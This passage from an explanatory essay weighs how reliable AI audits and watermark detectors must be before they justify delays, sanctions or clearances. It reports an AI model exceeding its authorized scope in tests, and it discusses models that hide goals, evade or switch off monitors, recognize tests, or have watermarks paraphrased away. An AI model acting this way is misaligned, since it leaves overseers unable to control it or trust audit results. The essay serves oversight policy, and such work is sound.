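The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts such rules, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on the proposal, then decided in May 2026 not to advance it. In June the committee above it sent the draft back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small fall conference on the draft. Bloomberg Law estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

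The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem, according to Williams's Proskauer article. The American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the term "machine-generated evidence" is so vague that, read literally, it includes a computer printout.

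The complaint about vagueness is fair, and a better definition could fix it. The redundancy objection is less convincing, because Rule 702 is about expert witnesses. If a party offers a spreadsheet of labels without an expert witness, the opposing lawyer has nobody to question about how often the labels are wrong. Still, judges may well apply the same conditions without being required to.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

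OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters article on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

Because this finding is about behaviour, a tester can check it by comparing the model's actions with its permissions. The results could still be misleading if the permissions were ambiguous or the tasks were unlike real work.

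OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra seems reasonable even if nobody had validated the tests. The company can retrain the model and release it later, and the company itself bore the losses from the delay. If a state had blocked the release, OpenAI could fairly have asked how often the tests flag models that behave well in ordinary use. If the model had passed, the same unvalidated tests would have been poor evidence that it was safe.

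### Whether to wait for validation

The case for requiring validation first is that legal rules tend to outlast the evidence behind them, as they did with bite marks. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, fear that this is happening with watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let software recognize AI-written text. European and California laws already call for AI-generated content to carry reliable or durable markings. Tamim and Khan tested three watermarking methods on 30 texts each. The detectors missed 70 to 83 percent of the texts before anyone altered them. When a small AI model paraphrased texts that the detectors had recognized, they no longer recognized the text in 199 of 200 attempts.

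They also scored each method out of 60 on criteria drawn from *Daubert* and from a guide to digital forensics. One method, Unigram, reached the 40 points required for conditional approval even though its detector missed 83 percent of unaltered texts. The experiment was small and did not include Google's production system, but it suggests that an application form for AI auditors could also approve a method that misses most of what it should detect, if approval depends on total points.

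At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the auditor registry "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. A supporter compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. But an accountant can check a company's cash balance against the bank's records, while someone auditing a model's goals has no comparable record to check against.

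Waiting for validation has a drawback for AI audits that it does not have in a courtroom. If a judge excludes an untested method, the defendant is still presumed innocent. A new model has no such default, because the developer will decide whether to release it while researchers are still working on the audits.

So others would act on unvalidated findings as a precaution. How strong a finding must be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Holding it back is the better choice when

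p × (harm from releasing a dangerous model) > (1 − p) × (cost of holding back a safe one)

If a false all-clear that puts a dangerous model into use would do 50 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, holding back makes sense whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. Criminal law requires a much higher probability before acting, because a false match can send an innocent person to prison. If convicting one innocent person is as bad as letting ten guilty people go free, as an old legal maxim suggests, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

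In the earlier example of an audit that falsely flagged 5 percent of models, a flagged model had about a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal. That chance is far too low to justify punishing anyone, but under these hypothetical costs it is high enough to justify delaying a release. A warning from the audit that flagged half of all models without hidden goals would not justify a delay, so even a precautionary policy needs a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If every warning delays a release, developers also have a reason to run fewer tests.

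PCAST's own position suggests a better approach. It applied its standard to testimony in court and left detectives free to use unproven methods for leads. Extending that distinction to AI audits gives something like this:

- To justify more testing, a finding only has to be plausible.
- To justify a delay that the developer can later reverse, it needs at least rough error rates.
- To support a sanction, it needs a measured false positive rate with an upper bound, from people with no stake in the result.
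- To support a clearance, it needs a measured rate of missed problems with an upper bound, under conditions close to the model's actual use.

This scheme is an inference from PCAST's distinction, and neither PCAST nor any legislature has adopted it. The Illinois law slightly resembles it, since a reasonable belief is enough to require an incident report, but a penalty requires a civil action.

Sanctions and clearances need separate error rates because a method can be good for one and useless for the other. In Tamim and Khan's test, the detector for the KGW watermark flagged only 9 of 30 watermarked texts but none of 237 paraphrased human texts. PCAST's formula puts its false positive rate below about 1.3 percent, so if the 30 percent sensitivity is right, a detection multiplies the odds that the watermark is present by at least 23. A failure to detect it multiplies those odds by about 0.7,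 which is very weak evidence that the watermark is absent.

### An invented audit report

Suppose a firm called Larch audits a model, M, that a few customers already use and that its developer wants to release to everyone. Larch's first draft reads, "We found no hidden goal of escaping oversight." That sentence can't support a decision because it gives no tested range and no error rate. A usable report would need at least the following. The entries are invented, and the last column gives the source of each requirement.

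| Part of the report | Invented entry | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether M tries to evade monitoring in at least 1 in 100 coding tasks, for any reason | Inference: behaviour is easier to check than intention |
| Model and access | M as of March 3; Larch had full logs but not the model's internal numbers | Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who warn that unannounced updates can make findings impossible to reproduce |
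| Tested range | 1,500 coding tasks of up to four hours | PCAST |
| Limitations | No tasks shared with other agents and none on customers' systems | AB 1405 |
| Signs that M recognized a test | In 200 of the 1,500 tasks | Inference |
| False positives in validation | 3 of 60 models without the behaviour, or 5 percent; upper bound 12 percent | PCAST |
| Misses in validation | 15 of 60 models with the behaviour planted, or 25 percent; upper bound 36 percent | PCAST for the rate; inference for the bound |
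| Who ran the validation | A university group with no stake in Larch or the developer, which published its data | PCAST |
| Who ran the audit | Names, methods, conflicts of interest and a signature | Illinois act |

Someone must also supply a prior probability. Suppose that one in ten models like M evades monitoring this often. With the measured error rates, a warning from Larch raises the probability that M does so from 10 percent to 63 percent. With the upper bounds on both kinds of error, the warning raises it only to 36 percent. A clean result lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 3 percent, or to about 4 percent with the upper bounds.

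Suppose that Larch flags M, and that the developer's published plan had promised never to supply such a model to anyone. The Illinois attorney general might seek a penalty. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. A probability of 63 percent meets that standard but 36 percent does not, so the warning alone is a weak basis for a fine. It is still a strong reason to search M's logs. A record of M switching off a monitor would be much better evidence, because a judge could check it without trusting Larch's method.

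If Larch clears M, the remaining 3 or 4 percent is still above the 2 percent threshold from the earlier example. The developer could reasonably release M for short coding tasks if the possible harm there is modest. But the developer could not cite the report to show that M is safe when working with other agents, which Larch never tested. The two error rates also come from planted behaviour, so they may not hold for a model that learned to evade monitoring another way.

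The reader would also need to know whether Larch was the only auditor. If each audit has a 25 percent chance of missing evasion, a developer whose model does evade monitoring could commission three independent audits and have a 58 percent chance of at least one clean result (1 − 0.75³). SB 813 does not require the developer to disclose the other two.
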